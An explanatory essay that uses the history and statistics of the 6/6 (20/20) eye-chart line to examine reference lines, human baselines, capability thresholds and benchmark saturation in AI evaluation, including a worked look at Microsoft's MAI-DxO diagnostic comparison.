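# The 6/6 line on the eye chart and AI capability thresholds: reference lines, ceilings and how to extend a scale

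## The eye chart and the line called 6/6

An eye chart measures visual acuity, the fineness of the detail an eye can make out. The person being tested stands at a set distance, usually 6 metres or 20 feet, and reads down rows of progressively smaller letters as far as possible. In the early 1860s, two Dutch eye doctors chose one row as a reference point, which opticians write as 6/6 in metres or 20/20 in feet. Most healthy young adults can read letters smaller than those on this row, although in everyday speech "20/20 vision" means perfect sight.

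People who test artificial intelligence (AI) compare a system's score with "human level", and several AI companies have published safety policies that call for stronger safeguards once a system reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. How closely these lines resemble 6/6 depends on what kind of line 6/6 is, which its history largely explains.

### A standard eye and a five-minute letter

In the first half of the nineteenth century, doctors tested sight with whatever print they had. According to de Jong's *A history of visual acuity testing and optotypes* (2022), the German ophthalmologist Heinrich Küchler complained in 1844 that even a single patient's file recorded changes in sight with objects of different sizes. Ten years later, Eduard Jaeger of Vienna published a set of reading samples that became very popular, but he numbered them only by their item numbers in the State Printing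 House catalogue. Because these numbers were not based on a unit of measurement, later printers could not copy the samples reliably. *What is Visual Acuity?*, a page by the eye chart maker Precision Vision, reports measurements of 20 current Jaeger cards, in which print of ordinary newspaper size was labelled J2 on four cards and J8 on four others.

Franciscus Donders, a physiologist in Utrecht who had turned to eye medicine, needed something better for his work on how the eye focuses. As Colenbrander (2001), in *The Historical Evolution of Visual Acuity Measurement*, tells it, Donders proposed a formula in 1861. He imagined a "standard eye" that could recognise letters five minutes of arc high, and he compared each patient with it. (A minute of arc is a sixtieth of a degree. At 6 metres, a letter a little under 9 millimetres tall fills five of them.)

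Magnification needed = size the patient recognises ÷ size the standard eye recognises

Visual acuity = 1 ÷ magnification needed

Acuity is 1/2 for a patient who needs letters twice as large as the standard eye does, and 1/10 for one who needs them ten times as large. The formula works even if no real person has a standard eye.

Donders asked his assistant, Herman Snellen, to turn this into a test, and Snellen published his letters the next year. He drew each capital so that its strokes were one fifth as thick as the letter was tall. A letter that fills five minutes of arc therefore has strokes one minute wide. In Snellen's *Test-Types for the Determination of the Acuteness of Vision* each row has a number, which is the distance in Paris feet at which its letters fill the five minutes. Snellen called that distance D, called the distance at which the patient could actually read the row d, and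 defined acuity as

V = d / D

Someone who can read row XX at 20 feet has V = 20/20 = 1, while someone who has to come up to 10 feet to read it has V = 10/20, or one half. Both distances are in the same unit, so the unit cancels. This was convenient because, as de Jong notes, every major European city then had its own foot. Snellen switched to metres in 1875, and the line stayed where it was.

### One result, three notations

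The fraction 6/6 is Snellen's d/D, left undivided. The top number is the test distance in metres. The bottom number is the distance, also in metres, at which the smallest letters the person can read would fill five minutes of arc. Much of Europe writes the fraction as a decimal, a practice that goes back to the French physician Ferdinand Monoyer in the 1870s. Researchers mostly use logMAR, which Ian Bailey and Jan Lovie introduced with a new chart in 1976. It is the base-10 logarithm of the minimum angle of resolution, which is the size of the smallest detail the eye can resolve, in minutes of arc.

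The Snellen fraction, decimal acuity and logMAR all come from the same angle. At distance d, the strokes of a letter in row D are D/d minutes of arc wide. If that is the smallest row a person can read, D/d is the smallest detail they can resolve, decimal acuity is its reciprocal, and logMAR is its base-10 logarithm. For example, an eye that can just resolve 0.7 minutes has a decimal acuity of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, and a logMAR of about −0.15. At 6 metres, the lower number of the fraction is 6 × 0.7 = 4.2, so the fraction is 6/4.2. This person can read from 6 metres what the standard eye can read only from 4.2 metres or closer.

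| Smallest detail (minutes of arc) | Fraction | Decimal | logMAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6/60 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6/12 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 6/6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 6/4.2 | 1.4 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 6/3 | 2.0 | −0.30 |

Lower logMAR scores are better, and scores better than 6/6 are negative, which confuses people used to fractions like 6/6. The advantage of logMAR is that its steps are even. Each row on the Bailey and Lovie chart is 0.1 logMAR lower than the one above it, with letters smaller by a factor of about 1.26, so letter size halves every three rows. Each row has five letters, so an examiner can also give credit for each letter (0.02) instead of deciding whether a half-read row counts.

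Snellen's contemporaries argued about how to express acuity as a number. In 1863 Karl Vierordt objected that it should be based on the square of the size of the image on the retina. His scale gives a patient who can read row XX from no farther than 10 feet an acuity of one quarter, while Snellen's gives one half. Snellen and Donders replied that opticians everywhere state the size of images in linear terms, and that the linear scale was simpler. Both scales give 1 for a patient who reads row XX at 20 feet, but Vierordt's gives lower values for patients with weaker sight.

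### What Snellen claimed for the line

In the English edition of 1862, Snellen wrote that letters of his design are "generally distinctly visible to a normal eye" at five minutes of arc. He required the patient to see them clearly and accurately, and did not count uncertain recognition. The 6/6 line therefore marks what a normal eye sees comfortably. Snellen also allowed for better eyes, since d, the greatest distance at which the patient recognizes the letters, may exceed D, the distance at which they span five minutes of arc. Colenbrander reports that Snellen described the level as one that normal eyes "easily recognized". Those words are not in the 1862 English booklet, but they fairly reflect its meaning.

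Snellen's booklet equates V = 1 with "normal acuteness of vision" and describes an eye that beats the line as more acute than "the normal average", which, read literally, makes the line an average. Snellen took this back twelve years later in a handbook chapter with the Swiss ophthalmologist Edmund Landolt, which de Jong quotes. He wrote that the angle of five minutes was "arbitrarily assumed" and did not give average acuity, which nobody could determine with certainty, although it came close to the mean if older eyes were included. He added that it was "by no means the maximum of normal vision", because many people, especially the young, saw better.

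A quotation often attributed to Snellen seems to conflict with the admission of 1874. LITFL's *Herman Snellen*, a page on a medical education site, quotes him as demanding an objective standard, reproducible everywhere, so that the measure of sight "ceases to be arbitrary". The page gives no reference, and the English text of 1862 does not contain the quotation, so it is weak evidence for his words. It does describe what he achieved, though, and the two statements need not conflict. An angle of five minutes is a physical quantity that anyone can reproduce with a ruler and a little trigonometry. Two clinics that use it are measuring the same thing, which was never true of Jaeger's catalogue numbers. Writing "1" beside that angle, rather than beside four minutes or six, is a convention. Precision Vision compares it with the standard foot, whose length has nothing to do with the average American's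 foot. If Snellen had chosen four minutes, every acuity on record would have a different number, but people's eyesight would be the same.

Besides a reproducible angle, an eye test needs rules about what to show and what counts as having seen it. Letters of the same size differ in difficulty. In tests by the American vision scientist Louise Sloan, 94% of eyes read the letter Z correctly and only 70% read the S. Snellen had already left out several letters for this reason. Doria recounts in *Searching for the Normal Vision* that some of Snellen's colleagues went further, objecting that naming a letter is an act of judgement and that a pure test of sight should measure only whether two neighbouring objects look separate.

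Later accounts have tended to describe the convention differently. The summary of *Snellen and his optotypes* (2012) defines D as the distance at which a normal eye can "just distinguish" the letters. That would put 6/6 at the edge of normal sight, whereas Snellen asked for letters seen distinctly. Precision Vision states that Snellen chose the level so that all healthy young adults would exceed it, which may err in the other direction. Most do exceed it, but Snellen mentions no such purpose in his 1862 booklet.

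### How well people actually see

Donders wanted to know how acuity changes with age, and he gave the question to a doctoral student, de Haan. De Haan tested people with prototypes of Snellen's letters and published his results in 1862, the same year as the chart. In Colenbrander's plot of those results, the youngest groups average about −0.16 logMAR, or roughly 6/4.2, and the oldest about +0.10, somewhat worse than 6/6. So the people who set the 6/6 line had evidence almost from the start that young people see better than 6/6 on average.

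In 1893 Boerma and Walther repeated de Haan's work with people aged 40 and over. According to a notice of their paper in Greeff and Hess's *Literaturbericht*, a German survey of new research, de Haan's results for older people were suspect because the 1862 averages fell unusually steeply between 50 and 60, perhaps because he had not excluded eyes with subtle disease.

Modern data support this. *Visual-Acuity Changes Throughout Adulthood in Normal, Healthy Eyes* (Elliott and colleagues, 1995) combined measurements from 223 people aged 18 to 80 who had disease-free eyes and wore the best possible lenses. The logMAR charts had rows small enough to measure the limits of good eyes. Average acuity was −0.13 at ages 18 to 24 and reached its best, −0.16, at 25 to 29. It then worsened slowly, but past 75 it was still −0.02, slightly better than 6/6. These results match de Haan's almost exactly for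 young people but are better than his for old people. *Age-related course of visual acuity obtained with ETDRS 2000 charts* (2019) provides a stricter test because it looks at individuals rather than averages. Among its 200 participants with healthy eyes, nobody between 25 and 64 scored worse than 6/6 in either eye.

Samples of the general population have lower average acuity because they include people with cataracts, diseased retinas and, in some studies, outdated glasses. *Low vision status and declining vision decrease Health-Related Quality of Life* analyses a nationwide Finnish survey that tested the distance vision of 6,674 adults in 2000. Average decimal acuity was 1.16 at ages 30 to 44, 1.03 at 55 to 64, 0.88 at 65 to 74 and 0.58 from 75 on. The share of people reaching 1.0 fell from 94% in the youngest of these groups to 18% in the oldest. The overall average of 1.01 closely matches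 Snellen's remark of 1874 that five minutes of arc is about the mean once older eyes are included, though this is partly because the survey had no one under 30. When the survey was repeated in 2011 with 4,619 people, average acuity was higher in every age group and reached 0.99 among those aged 65 to 74.

*Cataract Surgery and Visual Acuity in Elderly Japanese* helps separate the decline due to age from the decline due to missing or wrong glasses, because it covers 2,873 people who were tested with their best correction and scored on the better eye. Their average acuity does not fall below 6/6 until about age 80. In the group aged 74 and under, the mean was −0.05 logMAR, slightly better than 6/6, but the standard deviation was 0.13. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of this group fell short of 6/6.

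The usual statement that eyes stay better than 6/6 until about 60 or 70 is Colenbrander's summary. It is sound, though the age at which acuity falls to 6/6 is later in studies that select their subjects more strictly. The statement also needs some care when applied to young people. *Causes of Reduced Vision in Australian Children* gives an average of only −0.04 for 1,649 seventeen-year-olds with correction, well short of the −0.13 that Elliott and colleagues found in a hand-picked group a few years older. Averages differ between populations too. Colenbrander's plot includes averages close to 6/3, twice the acuity of 6/6, from a 1981 study of Aboriginal Australians, and he had no explanation for the difference.

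A good score on the chart also doesn't show how well somebody sees in general. *Seeing into Old Age* reports on 900 people between 58 and 102, tested with the glasses they usually wore. On average, their acuity for crisp black letters held up reasonably well into very old age, but a large portion of them had serious trouble with pale letters, dim light or glare.

### What does limit an eye

If 6/6 is not the limit of eyesight, several things along the path of the light could be. The cornea and lens may focus light in front of or behind the retina, which glasses mostly correct. Smaller irregularities remain and blur each point of light, especially when the pupil is wide. A very narrow pupil removes most of this blur but adds another kind through diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through a small opening. The best compromise for a healthy eye is a pupil about 3 or 4 millimetres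 wide. With otherwise perfect optics, diffraction would then allow the eye to resolve details of about 0.4 minutes of arc, or around 6/2.4.

Then the retina has to register the image. Snellen began his booklet by explaining that the angle at which an eye can tell objects apart depends on how many light-sensitive elements the image covers. At the centre of the retina these elements, the cones, sit about half a minute of arc apart. The eye needs at least one cone per stripe to register a pattern of dark and light stripes, so the finest stripes it can register faithfully are about half a minute wide. The letters of the 6/3 row, which are half the size of those at 6/6, have strokes of that width.

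EyeWiki's *Visual Acuity Testing in Adults* makes an easy mistake, a factor of two, in explaining why 20/20 is the theoretical norm. It starts from the same spacing and arrives at a limit of one minute of arc, but that is the width of a dark stripe and a light stripe together. Each stroke of a 6/6 letter is one minute wide, so a stroke and the gap beside it take up two. The mistake makes the 6/6 line, which is a convention, seem to have a basis in anatomy.

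Experimenters can test the account directly with adaptive optics, which measures the blur of an individual eye and cancels it with a mirror that changes shape. Observers who look through such a system can see fine patterns at lower contrast than they could without it. At the centre of the retina, the finest detail they resolve comes close to the limit set by the spacing of their cones. A little way out from the centre, it falls short of that limit because the cones outnumber the nerve cells that carry their signals onward. Better optics therefore improves acuity only up to a limit set by the retina.

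Even this limit holds only for a particular task. Ernst Anton Wülfing reported in 1893 that people can see that one half of a straight line is shifted sideways from the other when the shift is only 10 to 12 seconds of arc. That is about a fifth of the one minute that his contemporaries considered the smallest angle the eye could distinguish, and well below the spacing of the cones. The eye can judge the position of a line from many cones at once, but to separate two strokes it needs cones in between.

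### Benchmarks and capability thresholds in AI

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which are programs that produce text and computer code on request and can increasingly use other software to carry out long pieces of work. Researchers measure and compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks may be exam questions, mathematical problems or faults in a program that the model has to repair. A model that solves 430 of a benchmark's 500 problems scores 86%, and no model can score more than 100%, however able it is. Researchers often give the same tasks to a group of people and publish their result alongside as a human baseline. This baseline depends on which people were tested, just as average visual acuity does.

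Unlike a benchmark score alone, a capability threshold obliges someone to act. Companies that build the most advanced models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published safety policies that describe levels of dangerous ability and the steps the company will take when a model reaches one. One such level might be the ability to give someone with little training substantial help in making a biological weapon. Once a model has that ability, the company commits to guarding the model's files more closely against theft, blocking certain requests, or holding back release until such protections are in place. The nearest equivalent in eye care is the minimum acuity that a licensing authority uses to decide who may drive, which may be well below 6/6.

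To apply such a policy, a company has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The policy describes an ability in words, but the company judges that ability from the model's results on particular tests, many of them built much like benchmarks.

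## Reference line, norm, decision threshold and ceiling, and where "human level" fits

### Five kinds of line on one scale

The meaning of a score above a line on the acuity scale depends on how the line was set. A *reference line*, such as 6/6, is a point that people fix by convention so that they can state other results relative to it. A *norm* is the average and spread of scores in a described population. In the study by Elliott and colleagues, for example, healthy adults aged 18 to 24 averaged −0.13 logMAR, or about 6/4.4.

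A *decision threshold* is a point at which a rule requires someone to act. British law requires car drivers to have an acuity of at least 6/12, with glasses if necessary, and bus and lorry drivers to have at least 6/7.5 in the better eye. A *test ceiling* is the best result that a test can record. If the last row of a chart is 6/5, everyone who can read that row gets the same score, even those who could read smaller letters. A *true limit* is the best performance that nature, logic or the task allows. The spacing of the cones limits letter reading to roughly 6/3.

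| Line | Example | logMAR | What would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | Car drivers in Britain, 6/12 | 0.30 | A change in the law |
| Reference line | 6/6 | 0 | A new convention |
| Test ceiling | A chart that ends at 6/5 | −0.08 | Smaller letters or a longer room |
| Norm | Healthy adults aged 18 to 24 | −0.13 | Testing different people |
| True limit | Spacing of the cones | about −0.30 | A different retina |

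The average young adult in this table sees better than the last row of the chart, so the chart could not have measured that average. Many research charts continue to 6/3, where the ceiling happens to be close to the retina's limit. The two are still separate, because doubling the viewing distance moves the chart's ceiling by 0.30 logMAR without changing the eye's limit.

People who call 20/20 vision perfect mistake the reference line for the true limit. An examiner can make a more serious version of this mistake by recording 6/6 and stopping the test when a patient reads that row easily, which turns the reference line into a test ceiling. If the patient could have read 6/4 that day but can read only 6/6 a few years later, the two records are identical, even though the smallest letters the patient can read are now 50% larger.

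Confusing a reference line with a decision threshold causes a different problem. A licensing authority that required 6/6 because it sounds normal would have turned away 82% of the people aged 75 and over in the Finnish survey of 2000. The right requirement depends on what drivers need to see and how soon, which can't be worked out from Snellen's convention or a national average. A driving licence isn't evidence of sharp sight either, since a driver who only just qualifies at 6/12 needs letters twice as large as those on the 6/6 line.

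### The argument from eyesight to AI

The comparison between the eye chart and AI rests on an argument with five steps:

1. Donders and Snellen set the 6/6 line by convention.
2. Many people see better than the line requires.
3. So passing the line does not show that an eye is near the limit of eyesight.
4. People set the lines they use for AI in a similar way.
5. So an AI system that has passed such a line may be slightly above it or far above it, and the scale cannot say which.

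The last step holds only when the test has few or no tasks harder than the line, or when the tester reports nothing more than a pass. Otherwise the scale still works, as a chart with several rows below 6/6 shows how far past the line an eye is. Whether the last step applies to AI depends on the particular tests and policies. The eyesight example is enough to check the first three steps.

The claim that the 6/6 line is a convention holds up well, since Snellen himself called the angle arbitrary. But he still needed an angle that could tell ordinary eyes apart, and letters a full degree high would have been useless for that. The line therefore gives some information about the norm. It gives no information about the limit of what eyes can do, because Snellen did not derive the five minutes of arc from one.

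Many healthy young adults exceed the 6/6 line, but not many of the oldest people in the Finnish survey do. Even so, a single reliable reading of 6/4 is enough to prove that 6/6 is not the limit, and the averages for young adults show that such readings are common.

Step 3 is easy to overstate. The first two steps show that the line is not the limit, but they don't show that the limit is far away. In eyesight it is quite close, because an eye at the limit set by the cones sees only about twice as sharply as 6/6 requires. Researchers learned this by studying optics and the retina, and could not have learned it by counting the people who pass the 6/6 row. Step 3 is sound as a claim about evidence, because passing the line doesn't show how far away the limit is. Anyone who argues that AI has a great deal of room above a human line, or that it has little, needs separate evidence.

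### Whether a conventional line means anything

Snellen could have put the line elsewhere, so whether an eye falls above or below it depends partly on his choice. If he had chosen letters of four minutes of arc, the line would sit about one row further down a modern chart. In the Japanese study's group aged 74 and under, the share falling short of it would rise from about a third to nearly two thirds, again assuming a bell curve.

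Moving the reference line would not change comparisons between eyes. If one patient needed letters twice as large as another did, that would still be true, and a loss of two rows would still be two rows. Longitude works the same way. The delegates who put zero at Greenwich in 1884 could have put it in Paris without changing the distance from Lisbon to New York, but navigators needed some agreed zero to report where they were.

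A conventional line is therefore useful for measuring from, and is misleading only if someone treats crossing it as an event. Nothing happens inside an eye as its acuity passes from 6/6.1 to 6/5.9. Lawmakers who attach consequences to crossing a line, as they do with the 6/12 rule for drivers, need a reason beyond convention for choosing that point. Thresholds in AI safety policies need one too, and their origins differ from company to company.

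### Which kind of line "human level" is

A human baseline is a norm, but people also use it in other ways. Graphs of model scores usually show it as a horizontal line, which makes it a reference line. It becomes a decision threshold if a hospital decides to use a system once the system matches its doctors. Anyone who assumes that a model has little left to gain once it matches people is treating the baseline as a true limit.

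How close people are to the limit varies from task to task. In noughts and crosses, a careful child never loses, and no machine can do better. In chess, people had centuries of practice and a world championship, yet computer programs still became much stronger than the best human players. Before those programs existed, human tournament results could not have shown how much better than people it was possible to play.

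A human-level score is also different from saturation, the state in which a test can no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that a benchmark may still separate models after they reach human-level scores. They leave human baselines out of their definition of saturation, partly because baselines are often unavailable or inconsistently measured.

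### How researchers make a human baseline

To make a baseline, researchers choose a population, recruit some of its members, give them the tasks or a sample of them, score the answers and reduce the scores to one number. Choices at each stage can change the result substantially.

In defining "human level", the choice of people often matters most, as it does in studies of eyesight. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) introduced a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects and reported two human scores. Workers hired online, without special training, scored 34.5%. The paper estimates that experts would score 89.8%, based partly on top candidates' scores in real exams. A model scoring 60% would be far above the first human level and a third below the second.

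Researchers also have to decide which score represents the group. They could defensibly use the average member's score, the best member's score or the score of the answer that most members agree on. The best member may score twice as high as the average one.

Time, tools and pay affect how much of their ability people show. People who can consult a textbook will usually outscore equally able people who can't. A flat fee for each answer rewards people for hurrying, while a bonus for each correct answer gives them a reason to check their work. Few skilled people will sit through tasks that take hours or days. Many models also score higher with more computing time or several attempts, so a fair comparison has to state the conditions for both people and models.

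Published baselines often leave such things out. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 of them and concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm claims about how people and models compare. It proposed a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting baselines.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, contains similar requirements. Developers who use a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. They should also describe any differences between the human and model versions of the test. Developers without a baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about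 their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the whole standard, including its requirements for baselines. All three gave some of the recommended details, but many were given inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

### A worked case: doctors and Microsoft's diagnostic system

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, found the right diagnosis in 83% of a set of very hard cases, compared with 36% for doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The study behind these figures appeared in *Science* in October 2026.

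The very hard set consists of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the work, describes how the researchers turned each case into a test. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or AI system asks for. If the file has no result for a test, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic one, because in early trials its reply of "not available" hinted that the doctor or AI system was on the wrong track.

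A second language model then compares the solver's diagnosis with the published one on a scale from 1 to 5. On the benchmark's public page, *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues count a 4 or a 5 as correct. A 4 means that a detail is missing but the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases and another chooses the tests. The others argue against the favourite explanation, watch the cost and check the panel's work.

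The human participants in the 2025 experiment were 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They used the same gatekeeper as the AI systems, had no time limit and could order as many tests as they liked. The researchers forbade them to use search engines, language models or other online sources, mainly because the cases and their answers are on the internet. On average the doctors were right 19.9% of the time, and the best reached 41%.

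A rule against looking things up puts doctors at a disadvantage they don't have at work. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that doctors in the later study scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online references.

| Cases and conditions | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard, doctors without references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 |
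| Very hard, doctors with references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

The system's score hardly changes from row to row, while the human score more than doubles. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) opens by reporting that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. That is correct for the middle row, but with other cases or other rules about references, an accurate report could have said "nearly four times" or "less than twice".

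The 36% also depends on the cases, which the journal chose for their difficulty and teaching value. Adding a hundred cases of sore throat would raise the doctors' score without any change in their skill. Benchmark scores in general depend on which tasks are chosen. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) notes that designers pick tasks that are clearly answerable, have checkable answers and cover a range of difficulty, rather than drawing them at random from everything people might do in a field.

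The most important choice was probably to test generalists working alone. In practice, a family doctor would send many of these patients to a specialist, and EconoTimes notes that Microsoft did not include teams of specialists. The test also has a human line above 83%. Every correct answer is a diagnosis that the journal published, so the doctors and laboratories behind the original cases score 100% by construction. This overstates their ability, since the test could only use cases with an accepted answer, but it means that whether a system is "better than doctors" depends on which doctors it is compared with.

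Working quickly may also have held the doctors back. In 2025 they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case. They had no time limit, but the researchers had asked them to complete as many cases as possible. A hospital would spend much longer on such a patient.

Other details make the gap harder to explain away. The 2025 doctors worked on only the 56 most recent cases and the main figures for AI systems covered all 304, but the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set. Staff doctors regraded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the automatic judge on five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly. Even the best individual doctor in 2025 scored about half of what MAI-DxO scored in 2026.

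MAI-DxO is therefore well above the norm for individual generalists on simulated cases, and references narrow the gap without closing it. We don't know how it compares with specialists or how it affects patients' health. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The 2025 cases included no healthy people, so the researchers could not measure how often the system diagnoses disease in someone who has none. Nori and colleagues asked, but did not settle, whether such systems should be compared with a single physician or an entire hospital team, and more data from the same 21 doctors would not have answered that question.

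### A scale made of human percentiles

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale made up almost entirely of human norms. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Level 0 is "No AI". Above that, a system is "Emerging" if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, "Competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. The paper rates narrow systems, built for one kind of task, separately from general ones, and it rated the ChatGPT of that time as an "Emerging" general system.

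The scale improves on a bare "human level" because it specifies which people a system has to beat. For a skill such as writing English, the comparison is only with literate adults who are fluent in English. The cut-offs are conventions, since the 90th percentile has no special significance that the 88th lacks. They are reference lines drawn on a norm, much as 6/6 is a round number set near ordinary eyesight.

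A percentile scale based on people also gives the same score to everything that outperforms all of them. On such a scale of eyesight, an eagle and a space telescope would both get the top mark. *Levels of AGI* listed the chess program Stockfish as "Superhuman" in its narrow field in 2023, and Stockfish has become stronger since then without changing level.

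## Saturation: when a test can no longer tell strong systems apart

Many eye charts have the same weakness as a scale of human percentiles, because everyone beyond a certain point gets the same mark. Khoramnia, Auffarth and colleagues (2022), in *Refractive Outcomes after Cataract Surgery*, note that Snellen charts usually stop at 6/5 or 20/15 (the same as 6/4.5). Examiners don't always need smaller rows, though. The guide *How to detect myopia in the eye clinic* treats 6/6 as showing no refractive error even if the chart has smaller lines, such as 6/5 or 6/4.

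Healthy young adults average slightly better than 6/4.5, so about half of them could read the last row of a chart that ends there. *Subjective refraction and prescribing styles used by UK optometrists* points out that the chart would then not show whether their vision had improved slightly with a new prescription. At least 93% of the optometrists surveyed do not test young patients to the limit of what they can read, and 22% do not do so for older patients either.

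To see how this affects an average, suppose five people get new glasses and each can then read three more letters, an improvement of 0.06 logMAR. The chart ends at 6/5, or −0.08 logMAR, and the examiner gives credit for each letter.

| Person | True, before | True, after | Recorded, before | Recorded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
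| C | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| D | −0.14 | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| E | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Average | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.024 | −0.052 |

The true average improves by 0.06, but the recorded average improves by only 0.028. In the records, D and E appear not to have benefited at all. With the new glasses, C, D and E all have the same record, although the smallest letters C can read are 38% larger than the smallest E can read. The error in the average grows as the group improves, from 0.036 before the new glasses to 0.068 after. An examiner who wrote "−0.08 or better" would at least warn readers that the true figure might be better.

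AI researchers run into the same problem when they test whether a technique helps a model. *SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) tested three language models on 47 planning tasks, such as arranging travel for someone whose preferences conflict. Adding an example of how the person had applied each preference in the past raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's by 0.029 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.002. Claude already had a perfect score on 35 of the 47 tasks. Before the examples were added, the three models' scores ranged from 0.710 to 0.954, and a model at 0.954 can gain at most 0.046, about half of what Llama gained. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether the examples are of no use to a strong model or help it only on harder tasks.

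### How much a task tells you

Exam designers use a formula for the chance that someone succeeds at a task:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the ability of the person or model, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how steeply the chance of success, P, rises around that difficulty. The graph of P against ability is an S-shaped curve called the item response curve. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty. With a = 1, it is 88% for a model two units above the task's difficulty and 98% for one four units above.

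A task is most useful where a small difference in ability changes the likely result. The slope of the curve, aP(1 − P), gives the size of that change. The variance of a right-or-wrong result, P(1 − P), gives the noise around it. Squaring the slope and dividing by the variance gives the information in one task:

Information = a²P(1 − P)

Information from separate tasks adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, all with a = 1 and b = 0, each task contributes 0.25 for a model at θ = 0, so the total is 25 and the standard error is 0.2. For a model at θ = 4, each task contributes only about 0.018, so the standard error rises to about 0.75.

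| Ability θ | Expected score | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.31 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.75 |
| 6 | 99.8% | about 2 |

An improvement from 0 to 2 raises the expected score by 38 points, while an equally large improvement from 4 to 6 raises it by less than 2 points. Someone who looked only at the scores would think progress had almost stopped.

The standard error becomes a poor guide near the top, because a model may get everything right. On this benchmark, a model at θ = 3.5 would get all 100 tasks right about 5% of the time, so a perfect score is reasonable evidence of an ability above 3.5, but it sets no upper limit on that ability. A perfect score on a safety test doesn't set an upper limit either.

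To measure a model at θ = 4 as precisely as the benchmark measures one at θ = 0, its designers would need about 1,400 tasks of the old difficulty, or 100 tasks with b = 4. Harder tasks are the obvious choice, but they can be too hard, since each task reveals as little about a model that solves 2% of them as about one that solves 98%. Esposito and Zhang use the same idea in a model of how benchmarks lose their value. In their model, a task also becomes less useful if developers have trained for it or it has leaked into the training data, and replacing it costs more as AI improves, because fewer people can write a suitable one.

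### A study of 60 benchmarks

The calculation above assumes that every task's difficulty is known. Researchers with only a published table of scores usually don't know it, so they need another way to decide whether a benchmark is saturated. Akhtar and colleagues began with 190 benchmarks that appeared in 61 reports by major AI developers between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that developers had used repeatedly and that had enough published scores, then added others to fill gaps, bringing the total to 60.

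A benchmark is called saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that anyone seems able to get. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are not close to that limit, the benchmark has stagnated. Five models that all score about 30% might be an example of stagnation, and a new kind of model could spread the scores out again.

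Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. For a benchmark of n tasks, they calculate

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / n^α)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

Index = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the two models divided by the uncertainty in that gap. The index is 1 when the gap is zero and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The exponent α reduces the effect of the benchmark's size. At the default of 0.5, a benchmark of 400 tasks counts as if it had 20. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high.

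Suppose that the best model scores 0.95 on a benchmark of 400 tasks and the fifth best scores 0.92. The label then depends heavily on α:

| α | Tasks counted | R | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.99 | very high |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.39 | 0.86 | high |
| 1 | 400 | 1.72 | 0.05 | low |

Whether a benchmark counts as saturated therefore depends partly on a convention, as does whether eyesight counts as better than 6/6. α is set to 0.5 because benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and with α = 1 the largest would almost never count as saturated, however close their top scores were.

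If sampling were the only source of error, α = 1 would be correct, but some errors do not shrink as a benchmark gets longer. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, varied between 74% and 80% depending on how researchers set up the test. This six-point range is twice the three-point gap in the example, and more questions would not remove it. Setting α to 0.5 makes a rough allowance for such errors, though there is no particular reason to prefer it to 0.4 or 0.6.

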